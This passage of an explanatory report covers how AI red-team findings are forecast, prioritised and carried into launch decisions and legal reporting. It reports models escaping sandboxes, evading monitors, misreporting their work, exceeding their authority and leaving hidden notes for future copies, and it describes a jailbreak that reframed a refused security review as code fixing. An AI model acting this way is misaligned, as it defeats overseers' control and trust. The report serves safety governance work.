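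Both methods need a model that people are already using. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI estimates prevalence before a release by replaying old conversations with the new model. The researchers take a random sample of user messages from ChatGPT and cut off each conversation after the sampled message. The new model writes the next reply, and graders check it for known kinds of misbehaviour. The forecast is the share of replies that show each kind. After the release, the same graders check real conversations to measure how accurate the forecast was.

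OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the figure of 2,000 for finding B were too high by that factor, the corrected figure would be about 1,333, and B would still rank ahead of A.

The largest error for GPT-5.4 was much worse and concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator but presents this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real product. They estimate that the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 with a perfect simulation.

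The simulation also did no better overall than assuming the new model would misbehave as often as the old one. It did better on behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, beating that assumption in eight of 11 cases. Across several releases, it correctly predicted the direction of such changes 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual tests on difficult prompts. That comparison covers only disallowed content, because the usual tests don't measure the other behaviours.

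The method has an important gap for red-team findings because its sample leaves out business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, users who don't share their data, and developers who use the model through its API. Someone planning to misuse the model might well be in one of these groups.

The method also can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. On a service with 100 million messages a day, a behaviour just below that limit would occur almost 500 times daily. OpenAI therefore still relies on red teaming and targeted tests for rare, severe failures.

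External testers can use a less accurate version that starts from public chatbot conversations. OpenAI's average error was a factor of 2.44 when it started from one such collection, WildChat, compared with 1.75 when it started from its own recent data.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from small tests

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict behaviour too rare to appear in a test. A query the model nearly always refuses may still work once in 10,000 tries, and their method uses this chance, which they call the query's elicitation probability, p. The more queries people send, the higher the largest p among them is likely to be.

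The researchers measure p for each query in a small test and convert it to a score:

score = −log(−log p)

They take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between each score and the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. Extending the line to a share of 1 in n gives a forecast for the most dangerous of n queries. In terms of p, the line means that:

−log(highest p among n queries) = C × n^(−k)

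The constants C and k come from the fitted line. The formula has the same shape as the curve for best-of-N jailbreaking, but it describes the single most dangerous query rather than the share of requests an attacker can break.

Suppose the highest p, the probability that a given query works, is 1 in 10,000 among 100 queries and 1 in 1,000 among 1,000 queries. The tenfold increase in queries has cut −log p by a quarter. If each further tenfold increase does the same, the highest p will be about 0.56% among 10,000 queries and 2.1% among 100,000. The developer would learn that somebody will probably send a query that works about one time in 50, although no query in the test worked more than one time in 1,000.

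As with repeated attempts at one attack, small probabilities also add up across many different queries, even if no single query is dangerous.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 computer-generated queries for each. When they used 900 queries to forecast the most dangerous of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all test sizes and models.

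The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the 28% of forecasts that were off by more than a factor of ten must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Many of these misses probably involved very small probabilities, since the average absolute error was below 0.02. The method underestimated the danger 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

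A forecast accurate to within a factor of ten is enough to tell a 1-in-100 risk from a 1-in-a-million risk, but not to rank findings A and B, whose order depends on a factor of two.

The tests were also easier than a real deployment. Most of them measured the chance of one specific harmful sentence, and the simulated attackers didn't adapt to the model's answers. The largest forecasts covered about 1,000 times as many queries as the test, but a billion real queries is a million times as many as a 1,000-query test.

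Newer methods measure small probabilities more efficiently. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) modifies the model so that it gives harmful answers more often, then corrects the estimate for this change. This can measure a probability of about 1 in 10,000 with 500 samples, while 500 ordinary samples would have a 95% chance of containing no harmful answer. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimates the chance of extreme resource consumption in 12 models. These estimates all depend on a given query or set of queries, so they can't predict what attackers will try.

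### What attackers are likely to try

After testing more than 100 Microsoft products, Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that simple attacks often work as well as sophisticated ones, and that real adversaries are more likely to use them. They cite a study of 100 web pages that seemed to have fooled an automated phishing detector, mostly through tricks such as cropping images and stretching logos. Handwritten jailbreaks also circulate on forums far more widely than the character strings that researchers optimise by computer.

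If two findings are equally severe, the one that can be exploited with only ordinary language should usually be fixed first. In one of Microsoft's tests, a model usually refused harmful requests in text but often complied when the same kind of request appeared as writing on an image, which anyone with a photo editor could make. Simplicity matters less for catastrophic harms, because the few people who want to cause them may be willing to spend months on an attack.

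Ranking findings one at a time can also hide an attack that combines them. In another operation, Microsoft's team used prompts in a less widely spoken language to discover a product's internal functions, then used hidden instructions to make the model write a script that ran them. Running the script extracted private user data. On its own, a list of internal function names might be ranked low and go unfixed for months. A team should rate the whole chain as one finding and block it at whichever step is easiest to fix.

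Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend starting with a possible harm and working backwards to the ways an attacker could cause it. This also helps teams set priorities, because it shows when a fix would achieve little. If attackers have three equally easy ways to steal the same data, closing one may barely reduce the expected harm.

### What a fix costs

A team can prevent more harm by considering how much work each repair takes. Suppose the librarians count a leaked name as 100 points of harm, a revealed ending as 1 and a blocked harmless request as 0.5. Each week, the chatbot leaks two names, reveals 150 endings to people who say they hold a particular job and reveals another 50 through chapter summaries. For each of three possible repairs, the last column shows the harm prevented minus the harm of blocked requests, divided by the days of work.

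| Repair | Harm prevented per week | Harmless requests blocked per week | Days of work | Net weekly harm prevented per day of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disconnect the lending database | 200 | 30 | 0.5 | 370 |
| Block replies that identify the murderer | 200 | 60 | 4 | 43 |
| Train the chatbot to ignore job claims | 350 | 5 | 10 | 35 |

The third repair prevents the most harm because it stops both the leaked names and most of the spoilers, but it should not come first. If the programmer started with it, names would leak for another ten days, even though half a day's work could stop the leak.

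The figures change after each repair. Once the first two are in place, the third prevents almost none of the harm listed in the table. It may still be worthwhile, because an attacker could use a false job claim to get something the librarians haven't thought of.

The people who find a flaw may not know what it will cost to fix. At Microsoft, the red team identifies risks and the product teams develop the fixes, so the product teams have to estimate the cost. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that one weakness may need several fixes, in which case the first fix may prevent less harm than the team expects.

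A wide safety margin blocks some legitimate requests, which are easy to overlook because the people affected rarely file a security report. Resilient Cyber describes a case in which Fable 5's classifier blocked its writer's request for recent research on jailbreaks and switched him to an older model. A team should run a proposed safeguard on ordinary requests before release and count how many it blocks.

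Some flaws have no lasting fix. Resilient Cyber describes a proof by Apostol Vassilev of the US standards agency NIST that no finite set of safeguards can withstand every possible attack. Repairs can still make attacks slower and more expensive. But a formula that divides by the cost of a complete fix would rank an unfixable flaw last, however dangerous it is.

When a finding has no permanent fix yet, the team should rank the best available temporary measure, such as removing a tool, restricting access or watching for the attack. The team should also keep the finding open and set a date to review it, because people may otherwise start treating the temporary measure as a solution.

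### Asking a model to set the order

A language model could rank thousands of findings in an afternoon, but there is little direct evidence that it would rank them well. The closest evidence comes from *CyberThreat-Eval* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which tested four models on articles about cyberattacks from the daily work of a large technology company. The models first decided which articles deserved further analysis, then gave those articles a priority score. Their scores exactly matched the company experts' scores only 55% to 60% of the time.

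The first step produced many false alarms. GPT-4o missed almost nothing when it read short summaries, but its published error rates imply that it accepted about 273 articles, of which the experts had accepted only 98. The two models trained on the analysts' earlier decisions had similar false-alarm rates, and their priority scores matched the experts' only slightly more often.

This is indirect evidence about AI red teaming, because articles about cyberattacks describe past events and red-team transcripts show what might happen. The models were also old when the study appeared in March 2026, and newer ones may do better. Exact match is a strict test because it counts a score one point off as a complete failure.

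For a more relevant test, a team could have a model rank 100 of its own old findings that experts have already ranked by urgency, then count how many of the experts' top ten appear in the model's top 20. Ranking a mild spoiler 40th instead of 60th does little damage, but ranking the loan disclosure 40th could leave it unfixed for weeks.

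## How findings reach release decisions

One person can switch off the library's chatbot, but at a company that develops AI models, a serious finding usually passes through several groups before it reaches anyone who can stop a launch. Any of those groups can decide that the finding isn't serious enough to pass on.

### From a tester to the chief executive

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out who decides on the most serious risks: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up its own development. It covers severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

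Before OpenAI launches a model, automated tests measure what it can do, and staff compile the results in a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. If the group needs more evidence, it can ask for deeper research, including red teaming by experts.

When a model crosses a threshold, staff also write a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the safeguards against each, the evidence that they work and the risk that remains. A jailbreak matters mainly for this second report, because it can show that a listed safeguard doesn't work.

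The advisory group can then recommend launching, ask for more tests, or propose different safeguards or launch conditions. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and can make it without the group. A committee of the board can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

Any employee can report a suspected breach of the framework. The advisory group may ask outside experts for an opinion, but the framework gives them no vote.

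In May, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices fit new laws. This document has a lower threshold for harm than the *Preparedness Framework*. It covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A jailbreak that could help someone kill 200 people would therefore fall under it but not meet the *Preparedness Framework*'s definition of severe harm. A chatbot that flatters its users probably falls under neither, so someone has to raise the problem in the ordinary product review.

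### Stopping work in an emergency

Some findings have to be escalated before a launch review. In July 2026, OpenAI models that were taking an internal test compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI promised to take its review of the incident to the advisory group and the board committee. Escalation also depends on monitoring, and The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI admitted it had not been monitoring the model that escaped.

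According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company's monitoring software now pages the safety, security and research teams if it detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary. OpenAI expects the teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This is a good rule because people who want to continue the activity have to show that it is safe, and a slow investigation leads to a pause.

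On 20 September, an agent in training got around a block on internet access and reached a public chatbot. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. If the 30-minute rule applied to this alert, OpenAI should have stopped the run much sooner.

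OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. It also built a control that can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, though this doesn't shorten the time people take to decide to give that order.

### Where the rules leave room for judgment

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if, for example, it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical model needs them during development too. Under the framework, OpenAI is to halt further development until it has specified what safeguards would be adequate for a Critical model.

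People have to interpret these triggers. OpenAI sets in advance the test scores that indicate a threshold, then combines them with what it calls "holistic judgment". The safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but "sufficiently" has no numerical definition. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the blog ailabwatch, objects that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because its sections on safeguards generally don't state a level of assurance.

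Some vagueness may be justified, because a fixed limit on attack success rates would encourage a company to choose a favorable grader or denominator. OpenAI could still set a minimum for something harder to manipulate, such as the hours an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak. The framework lists red-team success for a given amount of resources as one possible measure but sets no passing threshold.

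OpenAI's governance framework explains that the company has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence, which is a useful rule for doubtful cases. But OpenAI may lower its own requirements if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm what happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the competitor. These conditions restrict when OpenAI can use a competitor's less safe model to justify weaker requirements, but they still allow it.

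Other developers divide the decision differently. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide jointly, and tied stronger safeguards to capability thresholds. Anthropic's 2026 rewrite relies more on regular risk reports and less on a promise to pause. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also names critical capability levels. Once a model reaches one, an internal governance body must agree that the argument for its safety is adequate before general release. At all three companies, reaching a threshold starts a review, and people inside the company decide what follows.

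### Five possible decisions

Suppose the library is about to launch a new version of its chatbot, and testers find the loan disclosure the day before.

| Decision | What the library would do | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Ship | Launch and watch the logs | Names may leak before anyone reacts |
| Fix and retest | Disconnect the lending database, then repeat the attack | The retest may miss a variant |
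| Restrict access | Let only the staff use it | Staff could still misuse it |
| Delay | Keep the old version until the tests are complete | Readers wait, and the old version may have the same flaw |
| Cancel | Abandon this version | The library loses most of the work |

Restricting access to a model leaves the flaw in place for everyone who can still use it. Delaying release also achieves little unless somebody uses the time to test or repair the product.

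OpenAI's advisory group tries to recommend actions that are as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while reducing the risk. This is sensible when the team understands the flaw. If nobody knows why a model is misbehaving, a narrow fix may correct only the examples testers happened to find.

Since autumn 2026, OpenAI has required a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before it moves to outside users (*Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026). The advisory group "may" review these decisions, so the post doesn't guarantee that every contested finding reaches the group.

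### What record remains

OpenAI documents the advisory group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can request a summary. For major launches, it promises to publish the scope of its tests, the results and its reasons for deploying, although it may redact details. Its governance framework also requires a written justification for accepting the remaining risk, including foreseeable conditions under which the justification might no longer hold. Those conditions are especially useful to a triage team. For example, if the justification assumes that no public jailbreak works, the next public jailbreak should automatically reopen the decision.

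Published records can also need correction. OpenAI (2026) revised GPT-6 Astra's scores on a health benchmark 19 days after launch because it had misconfigured the original tests, and it dated the change on the model's system card. Models that never launch may have a much smaller public record, since the promise to publish covers deployments. Much of what the public knows about the cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra comes from an interview that OpenAI's head of safety systems gave to *The Wall Street Journal*.

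### GPT-4o: good metrics against uneasy testers

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people and endorsed their doubts and angry impulses. In its review the following month, OpenAI acknowledged that some expert testers had felt before launch that the model's behaviour was slightly off.

The model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and trial users liked it. But OpenAI had no launch test for flattery, so it had no score to support the testers' concern. The company launched the update and began withdrawing it three days later, after users noticed the problem.

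The trial could not have settled the matter, because people often like flattery. OpenAI later called the launch the wrong decision and said it would let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the metrics look good.

A team can often turn a tester's impression into a number quickly. Suppose a tester feels that a library's new chatbot praises everyone's taste in books. The team gives the old and new versions the same 200 messages, and someone who doesn't know which version wrote each reply counts the undeserved compliments. The old version gives 12 and the new one gives 31. If both versions were equally flattering, a gap this large would arise by chance only about once in 500 comparisons. The tester can now show the decision-maker a measured increase in flattery, though the count doesn't prove that the flattery is harmful.

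### Claude Opus 4: a warning about an early version

Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, examined an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. According to Anthropic's May 2025 system card, the model tried in some tests to write self-spreading malware, forge legal documents and leave hidden notes for later copies of itself. Apollo advised against releasing that version inside or outside the company.

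Anthropic released a later version of the model. The company attributed the results largely to a flaw in the early version, which followed harmful instructions too readily, and reported that further training had mostly corrected the flaw. It also considered many of the test scenarios contrived.

Apollo's advice concerned an earlier version of the model than the one Anthropic launched, so the advice and the launch are compatible. Testing early gave Anthropic time to make repairs. But when a developer relies on a repair, the most convincing check is to have the same outside tester repeat its tests on the final version. The developer's own tests are weaker evidence, since the people who made the repair know which examples it was supposed to fix.

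### GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra: launching with a known danger

OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 even though the model's system card, released in July 2026, reportedly states that the UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for cyber requests in every round of testing.

The *Preparedness Framework* permits release despite a known jailbreak. OpenAI can argue that its monitoring will catch attackers, that it can quickly block known jailbreaks, or that only trusted people have access to the most dangerous functions. A jailbreak undermines the claim that the model resists attack, but these claims may still hold. If testers find a new jailbreak after each round of repairs, they will probably find another after the next. The decision then depends on how well the monitoring works, so the team should test the monitoring as hard as it tests the model.

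GPT-6 Astra crossed an explicit threshold when OpenAI could not rule out that the model had Critical cyber capability. OpenAI announced this in August 2026 and paused any work on the model that didn't meet its stricter security requirements, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run, which it restarted on 28 August under new safety and security requirements.

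Six days later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirms that the model is Critical and describes stronger protections against harmful cyber actions. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI limited the most powerful cyber capabilities to a small group of trusted testers.

The threshold therefore changed how OpenAI trained and released the model, but didn't prevent the release. That fits the framework, which requires adequate safeguards but does not ban dangerous capabilities. It is harder for an outsider to judge whether the safeguards were adequate, because OpenAI both set the standard and decided that it had met it.

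### GPT-6.1 Astra: cancelled after internal tests

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but cancelled the launch in September. Its safety team had found that the model sometimes continued with a task without asking permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and failed to report accurately what it had done. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), citing the *Journal*, adds that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor.

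Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and communicating about its work. She also said that OpenAI had made the model less likely to give up on difficult tasks, but that a persistent model may also be more likely to work around a missing permission.

The *Preparedness Framework* sets no maximum rate for such behaviour, but it does include reliable obedience to instructions as one argument that a capable model won't cause severe harm by itself. These findings weaken that argument. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that OpenAI cancelled the launch but planned to keep the underlying model and train it further for later releases.

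### What changed for GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, after scrapping an earlier release. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes the cancellation as a way to establish stronger safeguards and reports that OpenAI resumed training its most capable models only after cutting off their internet access.

The next day, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described wider changes. The company had begun to require stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training and to monitor every internal deployment in which a model uses tools. The system card, as quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, also describes better containment and tighter limits on who can use versions that refuse fewer cyber requests.

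These changes mostly affect the safeguards around the model, and the evidence about the model's own behaviour is mixed. On most of OpenAI's alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as intended, GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra. But it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, and in some tests it was better at evading the software that monitors its reasoning. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested.

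OpenAI had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of how the model reported on its own work, so releasing a model that does worse than GPT-6 Astra on a similar measure needs an explanation. GPT-6.1 may have been much worse than either, or OpenAI may have decided that better monitoring made up for the weakness. The comparisons with GPT-6 Astra can't show which explanation is right, but results for GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 on the same tests would help a great deal.

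OpenAI also found that the model had become less resistant to jailbreaks, and adjusted its refusals before launch. This kind of fix is usually easier for refusals than for honesty.

### What separated the findings

Five cases are too few to establish a rule, especially since companies publicise only some of their decisions. Still, the comparison gives reason to doubt that a stated threshold is what stops a launch.

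| Case | Published threshold | Fix before launch | Main evidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | None for flattery | None | Testers' impressions against good scores | Launch, then withdrawal |
| Early Claude Opus 4 | None that settled the matter | More training | Outside tests and written advice | Launch of a later version |
| GPT-5.6 | No pass mark for jailbreaks | Incomplete | Working universal jailbreaks | Launch |
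| GPT-6 Astra | Critical, which it crossed | Stronger safeguards and limited access | Capability tests | Launch after added safeguards |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | No published pass mark | None in time | Tests showing a decline from the previous model | Cancellation |

The only model that crossed a published threshold went on sale, while OpenAI cancelled a model over a problem that had no published threshold. Thresholds seem more useful for making a company prepare safeguards than for stopping a launch.

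Whether a fix was available explains more. Anthropic could retrain an early version, and OpenAI could restrict GPT-6 Astra's cyber functions. Access limits are less suited to containing a model that exceeds its authority, because it might do so during any customer's ordinary work.

The timing of a finding affects which fix developers choose and how hard it is to stop a release. Developers have time to train the model further if they are warned about an early version, but a warning the day before launch forces them to choose between shipping and disappointing people. Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra was probably also easier because customers could keep using GPT-6 Astra.

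The form of the evidence mattered most clearly for GPT-4o, where scores outweighed impressions. A drop in score from the previous model is particularly persuasive because decision-makers can compare the two results. New kinds of problem have no earlier score, so evidence of them tends to carry less weight. Reviewers should therefore be able to delay a launch long enough to measure a serious concern, even if they can't yet prove it.

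### When the person deciding gains from the launch

A chief executive who makes the final decision also has to consider revenue, investors and competitors. Suppose launching now would earn a company $100 million, but an unresolved finding carries a 1% chance of causing $20 billion in damage, of which the company would pay $2 billion. The expected damage is $200 million, twice what the company would earn, but the company's expected share is only $20 million, so launching is still profitable for it.

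The advisory group only partly corrects for this, because OpenAI's leadership appoints its members for one-year terms. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) relays a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team in late July, before a planned stock market listing. OpenAI denies disbanding the team.

Companies sometimes act against their immediate interests, as OpenAI did when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra and paused expensive training. But it made both decisions after the Hugging Face attack, when another incident would have been especially damaging, so they don't show what it would do under less scrutiny.

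One response is to require a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The GPT-4o launch team would then have had to argue that the update's behaviour was acceptable, and the testers would not have had to prove that it was harmful. OpenAI now uses safety cases. But the same company may both write and judge the argument, and can leave out an awkward finding. A tester who disagrees should be able to attach the finding to the case.

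Evaluators who work inside the company but for another organisation could see red-team findings before the launch decision. They would need access to failed tests and unreleased models. They would also need the right to tell someone outside if management ignored them, because otherwise they could only advise.

Outside evaluators can also disagree with the developer. OpenAI's high-level biology tests showed a slight decline for GPT-6.2 Astra, whereas Sequitur Research found large improvements in its own evaluation. thezvi suspects that the model recognised some tests and did worse on them, consciously or not. If so, this would affect both internal and outside testers.

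Independent auditors could check whether a company followed its own rules, preserved dissenting opinions and retested its fixes. An audit helps less when the rules are missing. OpenAI had no launch test for flattery in April 2025, so an auditor who checked only for compliance might have passed the GPT-4o update. Audits work better alongside evaluators who can question the rules.

### What developers must report to authorities

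The main laws on advanced AI models require developers to report incidents. Most red-team findings are not incidents, because they come from controlled tests in which nobody was harmed.

| Law | What the developer must report | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents and possible corrective measures | Without undue delay; the voluntary Code of Practice sets 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Duties since August 2025, enforcement powers since August 2026 |
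| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Safety incidents | 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

The EU code sets its shortest reporting deadline for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A developer has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, ten to report a death, and 15 to report other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

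California's definition of a reportable incident includes a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The definition excludes behaviour during a test designed to provoke it. If an agent disables its monitor in a scenario set up to see whether it will, the developer has a finding but no incident to report. If the agent does the same during an employee's ordinary work, the developer may have to report it within 15 days.

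The agent that reached a public chatbot in September 2026 is a harder case because it was in training, apparently not in a test designed to provoke an escape. Whether SB 53 required a report depends on whether the agent used deception and how much its behaviour raised the risk of catastrophe. A triage team should send such cases to its lawyers immediately, because the deadline can pass before engineers agree on a severity rating.

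Findings that aren't incidents can still reach the authorities through documents about the model. Developers that follow the EU code give the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, a report on each covered model's risks and safeguards. California requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they launch a model and to send the state regular summaries of the risks from their own internal use of models.

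A jailbreak discovered after launch can also require an update to the EU report. OpenAI commits to updating it if there are reasonable grounds to believe that the basis for accepting the risk has been "materially undermined". Suppose a developer accepted a model's cyber risk because expert testers had failed to find a universal jailbreak in 500 hours. If an outsider then finds one in an afternoon, the developer should reassess the risk and update the report, even if no attacker has used the jailbreak.

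## Disputes between finders, developers and governments

The head of the library can settle a disagreement among staff about the loan disclosure, but nobody has clear authority to decide when an outside finder, the developer and a government rate a flaw in a commercial AI model differently. In June 2026, such a disagreement kept two of Anthropic's models offline for nearly three weeks.

### The jailbreak that took Claude Fable 5 offline

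Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against hacking, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work.

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Katie Moussouris, a specialist in vulnerability disclosure who read their report at Anthropic's request, describes the work in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers gave Fable 5 open-source code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. It refused to review the code for security problems but complied when they asked it to fix the code. They needed several manual steps to turn the results into scripts for testing the repairs.

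On 11 June, Amazon took its findings to the Trump administration. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning. At 1 p.m. on 12 June, according to a source at Anthropic, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It barred all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone.

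The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and withdrew the order on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day with the classifier Anthropic had trained to block the reported technique.

### What each side was rating

Anthropic rated what the researchers had obtained. In its tests, less capable models such as GPT-5.5 had matched those results. By that comparison, the jailbreak gave attackers no uplift, which would mean the lowest rating on the scale Anthropic published in July.

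David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, judged the severity of the bypass by what the safeguards were protecting. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports his argument that it is hard to call a bypass anything but serious if it lets people operate a cyberweapon. An official told Axios that the administration did not see other models as national security threats, because they fell short of Mythos. On this view, it hardly matters that GPT-5.5 can find the same flaws, because its safeguards don't protect a model on the level of Mythos.

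The main question is whether the technique could also have unlocked the more dangerous abilities. Someone who thought there was a 10% chance that it could might accept all of Anthropic's test results and still want the model offline while engineers checked.

Amazon's tests, as Moussouris describes them, were poorly suited to showing whether the technique exposes abilities unique to Mythos 5. A model may recognise known flaws, such as Log4Shell, from its training data, and planted flaws may be easy to spot. A better test would apply the same technique to difficult, unpublished flaws that only Mythos 5 can find. Anthropic's post does not describe such a test. Anthropic reports that the technique "did not expose" any unique Mythos-level abilities, which is a weaker claim than saying it could not.

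Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, gave the best outside argument that the technique was limited in what it could achieve. He told Axios (*Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model*, 2026) that Fable 5 could write code demonstrating a vulnerability, but that only the Mythos models could turn such demonstrations into fully autonomous attacks. He added that Amazon was not claiming that Fable 5 could find every security bug in something as large as the Linux kernel.

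Stamos also organised an open letter against the order, which nearly 150 security leaders had signed by 16 June, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). The signatures are good evidence that defenders value these models, but much weaker evidence about Amazon's report. Moussouris, whom Anthropic had chosen to review the report, wrote that her fellow signatories had not read it and that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had.

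Moussouris predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour, and that any attempt would weaken the model for defenders. She was half right, since the classifier blocks the technique but also interferes with ordinary debugging. Blocked requests go to Claude Opus 4.8, which could identify the same vulnerabilities in Anthropic's tests. The fix does little to keep those results from attackers, so it makes more sense as protection against someone using the technique to obtain something worse.

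### Where the accounts conflict

Officials and people close to Anthropic gave Axios conflicting accounts, which appeared in *They screwed us* (2026) in June and in *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) after the models returned. S&P Global (2026) reports another explanation from Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau and testified to Congress in July.

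| Question | Administration's side | Anthropic's side |
|---|---|---|
| Was the launch reckless? | Anthropic knew someone could jailbreak the model and released it anyway | The government had explicitly approved the release |
| Did Anthropic refuse to act? | Chief executive Dario Amodei declined to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model | The company did not refuse to resolve the issue |
| Were the safeguards good enough? | The government's AI testing centre, CAISI, and the National Security Agency rejected the first repairs | CAISI agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong |
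| What was the order based on? | The government's own evaluation of the risk of spreading the model | Apparently one narrow jailbreak, for which the government offered only verbal evidence |

Some of these accounts are compatible. Anthropic may have offered to work on a fix while refusing to take the model down, and CAISI may have thought the safeguards strong overall but still wanted this gap closed.

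The jailbreak may not have been the government's only concern. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) carries a Reuters report that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's order cited possible use of the models by military intelligence in China, Russia and other countries. Tom's Hardware relays a claim that officials suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says the White House did not raise this when they discussed the jailbreak. A wider concern about access seems plausible, because the order covered Mythos 5, which already had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners. If access was the main reason for the order, no severity rating for the jailbreak could have settled the dispute.

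Bloomberg published the order on 16 June, according to Harvard Law Review, but none of these accounts gives the evidence behind it. Kessler told Congress that the government makes its own assessments of advanced models, but gave no results for Fable 5. Kahn (2026), in *‘Fix this code’*, notes that it was unclear why Amazon had tested the safeguards or when it first told Anthropic. Amazon would not discuss its conversations with the government, and the accounts do not name the other five companies.

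The most useful missing fact is why CAISI and the National Security Agency rejected the first repairs. The government's view of the severity would look much stronger if they had found a variant of the technique that reached harder targets, and Anthropic's view would look much stronger if they had found only new wordings that produced the same routine results.

Kessler also said that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* reports that Christopher Padilla, who oversaw export controls under George W. Bush, criticised the administration's "ad hoc, transactional policymaking". The government had rated the risk by a standard it had not published, and researchers who report jailbreaks make much the same complaint about developers.

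### Developers who grade their own reports

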